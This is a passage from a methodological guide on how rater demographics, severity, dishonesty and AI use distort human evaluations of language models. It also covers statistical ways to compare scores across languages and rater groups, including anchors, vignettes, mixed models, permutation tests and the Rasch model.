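The disadvantage is that the scores also reflect how harsh each rater is. For the group rankings, Kirk and colleagues avoided this by converting the scores into wins, losses and ties. But the study of small samples used mean ratings, and participants rated only 14 of the 21 models on average, so in a sample of ten, a model could lose just because the harshest raters saw it. This may explain part of the disadvantage of small samples.

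Kirk and colleagues later wrote that requiring participants to rank the answers, or collecting both ratings and rankings, might have been better. A good compromise for comparing groups is to ask raters which answer is better and then how much better. This takes little extra time and avoids most problems with rater severity. Evaluators still need a scale to judge whether an answer is good enough, rather than better than another.

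### What to ask raters about themselves

Questions about age, gender, education, country, first language, other languages used and frequency of AI use cover most of the effects described so far. PRISM also asked about employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and familiarity with language models. It found that 10% of participants were not familiar with language models at all, which helps in judging whether newcomers are represented.

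Fixed categories are easier to compare with a census, but may not fit everyone. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and received 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. When they used GPT-4 Turbo to group these, it classified "american" as White, so two researchers checked the groupings by hand.

### When raters misdescribe themselves

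Quotas give people a reason to lie about their traits. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four MTurk studies in which many workers did so to qualify. Some had read the criteria, and others worked them out after being turned away.

When workers lie about their background to qualify for a study, the data for rare groups are affected most. Suppose that 2% of workers speak Welsh as a first language and 5% of the others would falsely claim to. Among 1,000 workers, 20 claims would be true and 49 false, so 71% of the apparent Welsh speakers would be impostors. If half the workers spoke Welsh as a first language, the same rate of lying would make impostors only 5% of the group. Evaluators can reduce the incentive to lie by paying everyone for a short questionnaire that doesn't reveal the criteria, then inviting the people they need.

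False answers can also distort comparisons between age groups. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults, 18% of whom claimed to have done at least one of four things that almost nobody could have done, such as visiting the International Space Station. People who gave their age as 18–29 were especially likely to do so, probably because insincere respondents often pretend to be young. In an AI evaluation, such respondents could make young raters look more erratic than they are. The survey dates from 2024 and used opt-in panels, so the 18% doesn't apply directly to Prolific.

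Asking the same thing twice is an easy way to check what raters report about themselves. Cohen and colleagues asked for birth year near the start and age at the end, and excluded 56 of 1,829 people (3%) whose answers did not match. This catches careless answers and lies that raters forget they told, but not a consistent false identity. Exclusions can also introduce skew. Mercer's trap questions flagged graduates 11 points more often than people with some college education, so after removing anyone, an evaluator should compare the pool with the target population again.

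Language and location need stronger checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes tests of MTurk workers who had given poor survey data in the past. The workers saw pictures of objects that have different American and Indian names, and 96% used the Indian word, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The researchers concluded that many were people in India.

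*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) opposed language exams because workers could retake them and many avoided jobs that required one. The researchers instead told workers that they wanted native speakers and checked that workers' IP addresses were in English-speaking countries. But announcing the requirement encourages the kind of lying that Chandler and Paolacci found, and an IP address doesn't show what language someone speaks.

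Short tests are a better compromise. *Rethinking Annotation* used 15 questions before the main task. But such tests measure proficiency rather than first language, and a chatbot can now answer most of them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked Chinese speakers to write out a line of a Tang dynasty poem by hand, after an earlier study reported many bots posing as Chinese speakers. Only one submission looked AI-generated. *MENLO* checked vendor annotators' identity and location, required a language certificate from them, and interviewed its experts for 30 minutes. Interviews are practical for a few dozen raters, but expensive for the hundreds needed to compare groups.

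### Raters who use AI

When a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the chatbot's choice is recorded under the rater's age and education. The resulting error is the share of such ratings multiplied by the difference between how often the chatbot and the raters themselves pick a given system. Suppose raters are evenly split between two systems and the chatbot picks A 90% of the time. A's score rises by 0.4 points if 1% of ratings come from the chatbot, and by 4 points if 10% do. If the chatbot supplies 10% of younger raters' ratings and none of older raters', the data will show a 4-point age gap even though both groups are evenly split.

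The best measurement suggests that this is rare on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The true rate of AI use among these people may be higher, because most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

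About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's check for AI-written text doesn't cover. Researchers paid for nearly all assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision was recorded. Because 21 people produced 64% of the assisted submissions, limiting the number of ratings per person also limits the damage.

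Estimates vary widely by platform and task:

| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT use in Prolific submissions, 2022–2026 | 1% |
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Participants flagged for AI use in a short survey, 2025 | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on MTurk |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) | Respondents flagged as automated agents on ten platforms | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
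| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) | Respondents who failed tests for AI agents on seven platforms | 6–41% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) | Submissions with obvious AI text in one laboratory's studies | Up to 45% |

The figures measure different things, since someone who asks a chatbot for help is not an automated agent. The tests that gave the range of 6–41% also failed 2.4% of verified humans. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that the lead researcher on the ten-platform study works for Prolific, so the low figure for other platforms deserves some caution. But the studies that included MTurk all found it much worse than Prolific. An evaluator should not use unfiltered MTurk workers to measure human preferences.

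Preventing crowd workers from using AI is harder. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed AI use. The most common precautions were warnings and attention checks. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none, too small a change to rule out chance. After copy and paste was blocked on MTurk, many participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

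Asking raters whether they used AI isn't enough, because none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted it. The evaluator can also record whether raters copy the texts from the page, and show them a few pairs twice with the order reversed. Neither check is conclusive for any one rater, but together they can identify raters whose ratings need a closer look.

### The privacy cost

Each extra demographic question makes raters easier to identify. PRISM links people's age, religion and country to their conversations about subjects such as abortion, immigration and disputes at work. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, offered "Prefer not to say" for every demographic question and gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data. They acknowledge that someone could still identify a participant. Orlikowski and colleagues' prediction models had already identified individual raters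 by their unusual combinations of traits.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of raters being identified by asking only for traits they plan to analyse and by publishing age bands instead of exact ages. If they collect birth years as a check, they can delete them afterwards. They can also merge combinations of traits that few raters share before releasing the data, although this makes it harder for other researchers to check for skew within those groups.

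Identity checks can also drive away honest people. Only 49% of respondents in Mercer's study agreed to give their name and address. Among those who agreed, 12% answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of insincere answering, compared with 3% of those who refused. Prolific uses an outside company to verify its participants' identities, so evaluators who recruit there don't need to collect names and addresses.

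## Comparing scores across languages when the raters also differ

To compare how well a system writes in different languages, evaluators usually ask native speakers of each language to score the texts in that language. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AFRILANGTUTOR* to check AI-written language lessons in ten African languages. Native speakers of each language scored 100 samples on four criteria, including linguistic and cultural accuracy. If the Zulu lessons scored lower than the Swahili ones, they might be worse, or their raters might be stricter.

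### Why more ratings don't solve the problem

Suppose Hindi texts average 3.5 and English texts average 4.0, and each score is the quality of the text minus the severity of the raters. The Hindi average would fit a quality of 3.5 with a severity of 0, but it would fit a quality of 4.0 with a severity of 0.5 just as well. Adding any number c to both leaves the score unchanged:

(quality + c) − (severity + c) = quality − severity

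An evaluator comparing ten languages has ten average scores but twenty unknowns, because text quality and rater severity are both unknown in each language. Recruiting more raters of the same kind makes each average more precise but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. A mixed model (covered in the next section) can't separate quality from severity either, unless some raters or texts link the languages.

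Agreement between raters in one language doesn't show that their scores are comparable with those in another, because two equally strict raters can agree perfectly. *SSA-COMET* (2025), which tests ways of scoring translations for African languages, measured how well the evaluators for each language pair agreed. High agreement shows that the evaluators for one pair share a standard, but not that the evaluators for another pair use the same one.

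*SSA-COMET* also converted each evaluator's scores to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a score lies above or below that evaluator's own average. This removes differences in how harshly evaluators score, but if each evaluator judges only one language pair, it also gives every pair an average of zero. Scores of 40, 50 and 60 from an Igbo evaluator produce the same z-scores as 70, 80 and 90 from a Zulu evaluator, even if the Zulu translations are better. Z-scores are still useful for comparing systems within a language pair.

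For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), MTurk workers rated the accuracy of translations from English into 44 languages. The four lowest raw averages, all between 2.0 and 2.5, were for Amharic, Albanian, Latin and Polish. Polish's low score is surprising because far more text is available for training translation systems in Polish than in most of the other 43 languages. A few strict raters could explain the score, but so could faulty translations.

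### Nineteen experts in nine languages

Tests of whether people can recognise AI text have the same problem, since accuracy depends on both the text and the people. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, 19 annotators tried to identify human-written text in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. In most tests, they saw one human text and one AI text and had to pick the human one, so guessing would give 50%. All the annotators worked or studied in language technology and had experience with AI text. Even the six undergraduates had spent one to two years researching how to detect it.

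| Text | Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers (GPT-4o) | Five postgraduates and postdocs | 99.6% |
| English summaries of peer reviews | One undergraduate | 99.8% |
| Arabic news (SANAD collection) | One undergraduate | 100% |
| Hindi news | One undergraduate | 85.2% |
| Japanese news | One PhD student and one postdoc | 62% or 86.4% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Two people at master's level | 79.7% |
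| Vietnamese Wikipedia | One undergraduate | 50.7% |
| Vietnamese news summaries | One undergraduate | 80.3% |

The five people who judged Chinese answers were almost always right, while the undergraduate who judged Vietnamese Wikipedia did no better than chance. Education doesn't seem to explain this 49-point gap, since undergraduates reached 99.8% accuracy in English and 100% on Arabic news without having a degree.

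A higher degree did not guarantee a high score either. The Japanese annotators, a PhD student and a postdoc, scored 86.4% in the main results table but 62% in the appendix. The lower figure is probably right, because the 87.6% average for the table's 21 results is correct only if the Japanese result is 62%. With 86.4%, the average would be 88.8%.

The researchers attribute the lower accuracy in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese largely to Wikipedia text, which models can easily imitate because it is common in training data. In Vietnamese, accuracy was 30 points higher on news summaries than on Wikipedia text, which supports this explanation. But the Hindi and Japanese texts were news, so Wikipedia can't explain the lower accuracy in those languages. Accuracy on news articles ranged from 62% in Japanese to 100% in Russian and in some of the Arabic and Italian tests.

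Formatting may explain some of the remaining differences. One Italian postdoc identified every human article when the alternative came from GPT-4o, but only 88% when it came from Anita, a smaller model adapted to Italian. GPT-4o consistently put the headline between double asterisks, which made its articles recognizable after two or three examples, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote worse Italian. For the Japanese test, the researchers removed line breaks and other obvious formatting, so the annotators had fewer clues.

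The tests differed in other ways. The English annotator saw labeled examples beforehand, but the Vietnamese annotator did not. Arabic tweets appeared one at a time instead of in pairs, and accuracy on them was only 50.1%. As in the smaller *M4* experiment, most results depend on one or two people, so their individual skill can't be separated from the other differences. The overall average also weights Chinese heavily, because six of the 21 results are for Chinese. Averaging within each language first would lower the figure from 87.6% to about 84%.

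Comparisons are more informative when the annotators stay the same. The researchers rewrote their prompts to make the AI text more human-like and repeated 13 of the tests. Accuracy fell from 85% to 66% on Hindi news and from 100% to 66% on the SANAD Arabic news. The annotators had more practice by then, which should have raised their accuracy, so the new text was probably harder to recognise. However, the falls can't show in which language the models improved most, because the prompts differed between languages and an annotator who starts at 100% has more room to fall than one who starts at 50%.

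The study also asked ten people which texts they preferred. The five Chinese annotators generally favoured human text, while the three Russian and two Arabic annotators leaned towards AI text. These differences may reflect the individual annotators rather than their languages, because with so few people, replacing one could change a language's apparent preference. On news, for example, the Russian annotator who had recognised every human article favoured human writing, while the other two favoured AI writing.

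### Similar recruitment in three countries

A better design recruits raters the same way everywhere. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) had one survey company recruit 3,002 people, about a thousand each in the United States, Germany and China. They randomly assigned each person to audio, images or text. The text group read 15 real news articles and 15 written by GPT-3, all in their own language, and rated each from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human).

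After the researchers removed participants who were careless or unusually fast or slow, 2,609 remained. Average accuracy on text was 51.5% in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China. The study took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so these figures don't indicate how well people recognise text from current models, but the design is still useful.

The mix of participants differed by country despite the use of the same company. About 42% of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 21% in each of the other countries, and 2.5% were 65 or over, compared with 26% in the other countries. The share with a high level of education was 67% in China, 54% in the United States and 32% in Germany.

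These differences probably had little effect on the text results. Adding education did not improve the statistical model of accuracy on text, and age made only a small difference. In China, predicted accuracy fell from 53.3% in the youngest group to 50.5% in the oldest. *New results in AI research* (Koltermann, 2024) reports that Thorsten Holz, one of the researchers, was surprised by how few factors explained who could recognise AI media.

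When almost everyone fails a task, the results can't show much about who is better at it. The German audio recordings were easier to recognise as artificial, and age mattered much more for them, with predicted accuracy falling from 69% among the youngest participants to 51% among the oldest. Demographic differences could therefore reappear in a text study if some readers had learned to recognise AI-generated text.

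Frank and colleagues suggest that Germans did slightly better on text because GPT-3 had seen less German in training and wrote it less well. By that reasoning, the Chinese articles should have been the easiest to recognise, since Chinese made up only 0.16% of GPT-3's training documents. Each country's result is based on only 30 articles, and a different selection might have been easier or harder. Similar recruitment reduced the confounding but didn't remove it, because both the readers and the articles differed between countries.

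The real articles help reveal national rating habits. The table shows how often participants rated an article positively, meaning they thought a person had written it.

| Country | Real articles called human | GPT-3 articles called human | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.7% | 70.3% | 2.4 |
| Germany | 67.5% | 59.3% | 8.2 |
| China | 67.9% | 62.8% | 5.1 |

If participants had seen only GPT-3's articles, the model would have seemed 11 percentage points more convincing in English than in German. But Americans were also about 5 points more likely than Germans to call real articles human, and adjusting for this reduces the gap to about 6 points. The adjustment assumes that the real American and German articles were equally recognisable as human writing. It uses percentages rather than average ratings because the averages in two of the paper's tables contradict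 each other.

### How Arena's rankings change with language

A rater's severity doesn't affect Arena's pairwise votes, so Moondra and colleagues could compare rankings across language families. When they ranked models separately for each family, the top five models in their overall ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

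Some of this movement is due to small samples. English dominates chat logs of this kind, so many other languages have few votes. Moondra and colleagues ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes, which gives each of 52 models fewer than two appearances on average. If a model wins all its votes, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate of its strength, because a higher strength always fits the votes better. The software stops at some large number. Among equally good models with two votes each, about a quarter would win both and another quarter would lose both.

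Small groups of voters can make scores look extremely spread out. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping votes by language increased the spread of scores about a hundredfold, and they treat this as a sign that voters within a language agree. Their overall ranking has a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times as wide would imply that the top model beats the bottom one virtually every time, which a few dozen votes cannot establish.

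Comparing the language groups with random groups of votes is a better test. Moondra and colleagues did this and found that rankings for languages had substantially wider spreads than rankings for random groups. This suggests that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. Anyone with the released data could match the sizes. For a language with 80 votes, they would draw 80 votes at random from the whole dataset, fit a ranking, and repeat this many times. If the language's spread exceeded almost all the random ones, the number of votes alone would not explain it.

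Matching the sizes would still leave a problem, because the data don't show who cast each vote. Eighty votes in Swahili might come from three people, while 80 votes drawn from the whole dataset would probably come from many more. Votes by the same person tend to agree, so the Swahili votes could look unusually consistent even if language had no effect. To rule this out, the random groups would also need to match the language groups in votes per person, which requires anonymous voter codes.

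The paper's figure for cancelled votes is also unreliable. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 of those for A, so 80% of the votes cancel. The share in the Arena data is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract but 72.28% in the introduction, which correspond to average splits of about 67 to 33 and 64 to 36. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so neither figure is safe to quote until someone recalculates the share from the released votes.

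Even a correct figure would not show that groups of voters disagree. If all voters had the same taste and chose at random between equally good answers, two equally good models would each win about half the votes, and nearly all the votes would cancel out.

Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings together could account for more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. They interpret the five rankings as clusters of preferences, but the 96% doesn't show that there are five kinds of voter, because they judged each vote by whichever ranking fitted it best. A confident ranking and its exact reverse would account for every vote under that method, since one of the two must place the winner higher.

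The overall ranking is also more informative than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, no model in the top 50 has more than a 53% chance of beating another. That figure appears to come from a 50-point gap on Arena's website, which would give the leader a 57% chance on the usual Elo scale. In the ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted themselves, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which gives the leader a 66% or 82% chance, depending on which of the paper's two conversion formulas applies.

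Even a real change in a model's rank between languages may come from differences in writing quality, choice of topic or formatting instead of taste. Presentation can affect rankings within a single language too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They found that adjusting for formatting, length and features such as vocabulary variety moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

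One version of Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th after an adjustment for formatting alone. Heavy use of bold text and lists may therefore explain its high rank, which could have been mistaken for evidence that a French company's model writes better French or suits French taste. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because useful answers may also be longer and better organised. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings, and an evaluator comparing languages could do this for each language.

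### Having bilingual raters judge both languages

Bilingual raters can link scores in two languages because the same person rates texts in both. Suppose a chatbot answers the same questions in English and German. English-language raters give its English answers an average of 4.2, and German-language raters give its German answers an average of 3.7. Sixty bilingual people then rate answers in both languages.

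| | English answers | German answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of raters | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| The same bilingual raters | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The gap falls from 0.5 points to 0.1. If 0.1 is the real difference in quality, the other 0.4 comes from the German-language raters being stricter than the English-language ones. **This conclusion assumes that the bilingual raters apply the same standard in both languages.**

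That assumption could easily fail. If most of the raters grew up speaking German, they may overlook awkward English and score the English answers 0.2 points too high. The English answers should then score 3.8, and the German ones would be better by 0.1. An evaluator can check by recruiting people with each first language. Suppose German-first raters score the English answers 0.3 points higher than the German answers, while English-first raters score them 0.1 points lower. If both groups are equally lenient in their second language, averaging the two gaps cancels the leniency and leaves the English answers 0.1 points ahead.

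The estimate is also uncertain. If the gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% margin for 60 people is about 0.15 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.25, before allowing for the added uncertainty from the choice of questions. This range excludes a gap of 0.5 but includes zero, so it doesn't show that the English answers are better.

The chatbot should answer the same questions in both languages, but each rater should see each question in only one language. Otherwise, a rater who recognises the second answer as a version of the first may repeat the earlier score. Half the raters should start with English and half with German, in case people become stricter as they go on.

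The raters can speak different pairs of languages. If one group links English with German and another links English with Hindi, German can be compared with Hindi even if nobody reads both. This indirect comparison has a larger margin of error than either link. If each link has a margin of 0.15 points, the comparison through English has a margin of about 0.21. The comparison also depends on each group applying the same standards to both of its languages.

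### Sharing anchor texts

Raters can all score a small set of identical texts, called anchors, instead of judging both sets of answers. Differences in the anchor scores then show how severe each group is. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this method for 14 languages with professional translators who were each fluent in English and a native speaker of one of the 14.

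The translators scored, from 1 to 5, how well translations to and from English preserved the meaning. They also scored 1,000 anchor pairs, each consisting of a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence into English. Because both texts were in English, every translator could judge the same pairs. Licht and colleagues had chosen pairs on which earlier evaluators agreed, so each already had a consensus score.

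The adjustment is simple:

adjusted score = raw score + (consensus score for the anchors − this group's score for the anchors)

If the anchors have a consensus score of 3.0 but a group gives them 3.2, the calibration subtracts 0.2 from all of that group's scores. Licht and colleagues calculated each group's anchor score by taking the median of its evaluators' ratings for each pair and then averaging the medians.

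The adjustment made a large difference for Hindi and Bulgarian.

| | Hindi | Bulgarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, raw | 4.94 | 3.70 | 1.24 |
| Into English, adjusted | 4.64 | 4.19 | 0.45 |
| From English, raw | 4.95 | 4.07 | 0.88 |
| From English, adjusted | 4.66 | 4.56 | 0.10 |

Before the adjustment, the system seemed far better at Hindi than at Bulgarian, even though its developers had about 51 million pairs of training sentences for Bulgarian and fewer than 9 million for Hindi. The anchors suggest that much of the gap came from lenient Hindi evaluators and strict Bulgarian ones.

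Licht and colleagues also tried using professional human translations of the test sentences as anchors, assuming these were equally good in every language. This gave the same gap of 0.45 between Hindi and Bulgarian for translation into English. The two methods agreed less closely for Urdu into English, where the adjusted score was 3.86 with the shared English anchors and 4.14 with the human translations.

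Licht and colleagues had no correct scores to check the adjusted scores against, so as a partial test they compared them with an automatic score that measures overlap with a human translation. For translation into English, where every system was scored against the same English text, the adjustment raised the correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. This supports the method, although the automatic score is a rough measure of quality.

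The method assumes that evaluators are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing a translation with its original. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that these are different tasks. A Bulgarian translator might be lenient about English but strict about Bulgarian, and the English anchors would not reveal that strictness. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large project on translation between many languages, used the same method to decide which language pairs had reached an acceptable quality.

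An evaluator of chatbots could use English answers as anchors in the same way, but every rater would then need to read English. In countries where few people do, this would exclude many of those whose opinions matter. Translating the anchors would include them, but the translations might differ in quality, which would again make it hard to separate differences between raters from differences between texts.

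### Writing anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers often use anchoring vignettes when people share no common language. A vignette is a short, fixed description of an imaginary case, which everyone rates in their own language on the same scale they use for the real question. To study helpfulness, an evaluator could write two vignettes about someone who asks a chatbot how to reset a phone:

- **Weak answer:** The chatbot gives the right steps but doesn't mention that resetting the phone will delete all the user's photos.
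- **Good answer:** The chatbot gives the right steps, warns about the photos and explains how to save them first.

Suppose a German rater scores the weak vignette 2 and the good one 4, while a Brazilian rater scores them 3 and 5. Both then give a real chatbot answer 4. The German rater considers it as helpful as the good vignette, but the Brazilian rater places it halfway between the two. Because the same score reflects different judgments, the evaluator can compare where each rater places the real answer relative to the vignettes instead of comparing the raw scores.

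The vignettes work only if raters everywhere understand them the same way and judge them by the same standard as real answers. Raters might understand them differently if, for example, most people in one country back up their photos automatically, because the missing warning would then seem less serious. Interviewing a few people in each language about why they chose their ratings can reveal such problems before the main study. Raters might also be less careful with an imaginary case than with a real answer, so the vignettes should appear among the real texts and look as similar to them as possible.

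Vignettes work well for qualities that translation preserves, such as completeness, helpfulness or whether an answer addresses the question. They work much less well for fluency, because a translator can't turn an awkward German sentence into a Thai one that is exactly as awkward. Bilingual raters are usually the better choice for fluency, even though their first language can affect the results.

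### Checking how groups use the scale

Groups can also differ in how much of a scale they use. Some people readily choose the highest and lowest scores, while others stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles and have often found that they vary between countries. A group's average score on the anchors may not show these differences.

Suppose a weak set of anchors has a consensus score of 2 and a strong set has a score of 4. A cautious group gives them 2.5 and 3.5. Its average is 3, the same as the consensus, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would change nothing. But the group has halved the distance between weak and strong texts. The evaluator can correct this with a straight line through both points:

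adjusted score = 2 × raw score − 3

The correction turns 2.5 into 2 and 3.5 into 4. If the group gives one system 3.4 and another 3.2, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4. Without the correction, the systems would appear closer in that language than in the others, even if readers everywhere saw the same difference in quality.

Stretching the scores also magnifies random errors and can produce impossible values. When Licht and colleagues combined the shared anchors with the human translations to correct both severity and spread, the score for Georgian into English became 0.90, below the lowest possible rating of 1. Evaluators should use anchors that cover the whole range of quality and be cautious about adjusting scores outside the range their anchors cover.

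Before correcting any scores, the evaluator should look at individual raters as well as group averages. A difference between the groups is plausible if nearly all the Japanese raters avoid the ends of the scale on the shared anchors and nearly all the Brazilian raters use both ends. But if one Brazilian rater gives most of the extreme scores, the habit is that rater's own, and adjusting everyone else's scores would introduce a new error.

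## Detecting rater effects in collected data and in published studies

An evaluator who has the raw ratings can test directly whether groups of raters judged differently. This requires data with one row per rating that identifies the rater, the rater's age group or other trait, the system and the text. A reader of a published study usually has only average scores and a description of the raters, but these are often enough to work out how much the groups' ratings would have to differ to overturn the result.

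### Comparing the groups' scores

Suppose 40 raters under 35 and 40 older raters have each scored several answers from systems A and B. The evaluator subtracts each rater's average score for B from their average for A, then averages these differences within each group. The subtraction removes differences in how severely raters score overall. Because each rater contributes one number, the margin of error depends on the number of raters, not the number of ratings. If the differences vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, the results might look like this.

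| | A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters under 35 | +0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Raters 35 and over | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The interval for the difference between the two groups (bottom row) excludes zero, which is evidence that they differ. Many readers would conclude otherwise because the groups' separate intervals overlap slightly.

Even a clear difference between groups may not change the overall winner. A's overall lead here is 0.6 times the share of young raters, minus 0.1, so A leads in any pool where more than about 17% of raters are young. The older group's interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that older raters prefer B.

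### The mixed model

Simple subtraction works when every rater has scored every system. In most real data, raters have seen different texts and sometimes different systems. A mixed model handles this by estimating several influences on a rating at once:

rating = average + system + group + system-by-group + rater + rater-by-system + text + leftover error

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the ranking |
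|---|---|---|
| System | How much higher one system scores than another, averaged over the groups | Gives the overall ranking |
| Group | How much higher or lower a group scores everything | None, if each group rated all the systems equally often |
| System-by-group | How much more one group likes a system than other groups do | Can make the groups rank the systems differently |
| Rater | One person's severity compared with the rest of the group | None, if each person rated all the systems |
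| Rater-by-system | One person's liking for a system, beyond the group's | Can change the winner in a small pool |
| Text | How high answers to one prompt score, whichever system wrote them | None, if all the systems answered the same prompts |

The system-by-group term indicates a changed ranking. In the example it equals 0.6, the difference between the young raters' +0.5 and the older raters' −0.1.

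The model estimates the system, group and system-by-group terms separately, as fixed effects. It treats the raters and texts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary, as random effects. In R, the lme4 package fits the model with the formula `score ~ system * group + (1 + system | rater) + (1 | text)`. A logistic version without the severity terms handles pairwise votes.

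*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) used a simpler model to compare AI and clinician answers about diabetes, with terms for who wrote the answer, the patient case and the individual rater. To look for an effect of the raters' age, an evaluator can add age and its interaction with who wrote the answer, then fit the model with and without the interaction and check whether the interaction improves the fit more than chance would. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) made this comparison for simulated counseling sessions, although its evaluator groups were human experts and AI models.

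Many published statistical models account for some raters scoring higher than others but leave out the rater-by-system term, which captures raters favouring different systems. This omission can produce false findings. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own test of eight AI models that had summarised sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The conventional analysis, which compared the models sentence by sentence, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three people as a sample of all possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant. The raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed on average. When each rater was removed in turn, the top-ranked model changed in two of the three cases.

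Having the same three people rate more sentences wouldn't have helped. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would give a reliable ranking, but they appear to assume that the whole observed spread between the models is real. By their own test, disagreement among the three raters could account for all of it, so the number of raters needed might be much higher.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI systems that mark short answers. Statistical models that allowed only for different average levels led to over-optimistic conclusions, because a system could be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others.

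### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if raters were assigned to the groups at random. Biester and colleagues used one to look for gender differences. It needs fewer assumptions than a mixed model. Suppose eight people have each compared systems A and B many times. The four younger raters chose A in 70%, 65%, 60% and 45% of their comparisons, an average of 60%. The four older raters chose A in 55%, 50%, 40% and 35%, an average of 45%. The gap is 15 points.

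There are 70 ways to label four of the eight people "younger". In four of these, the "younger" group's average is at least 15 points higher, and in another four it is at least 15 points lower. Random labels produce a gap this large in 8 of the 70 labelings, or 11% of the time, so the evaluator can't rule out chance. With larger pools, software shuffles the labels a few thousand times instead of listing every possibility.

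A permutation test must shuffle demographic labels between raters, not between single ratings, or it will underestimate how large chance differences can be. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) shuffled whole demographic profiles among 104 raters who had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They explain that common tests assume independent data, but these ratings were not independent because many came from the same rater or concerned the same conversation.

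The test can detect only effects that change the statistic the evaluator calculates after each shuffle. Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. A group could score above 1 just because its members rate more harshly. To test whether groups rank A and B differently, the evaluator should shuffle the group labels and recalculate the gap between groups in how often they prefer A to B.

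Prabhakaran and colleagues count only shuffles on the side where the observed value fell, which would have given 4 in 70 in the example. Unless the evaluator predicted the direction beforehand, that figure is half the true chance of a false alarm. If the younger raters are mostly women, shuffling age across the whole pool could make a gender difference look like an age difference, so the evaluator should shuffle age separately among women and among men.

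### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it separates the quality of an essay from the severity of its marker. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. For each step on the five-point scale, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher score over the one below it:

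log odds = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of the step

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are 1.0 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which is a 73% chance. For a strict rater with a severity of +0.5, the log odds for the same summary are 0, which is a 50% chance.

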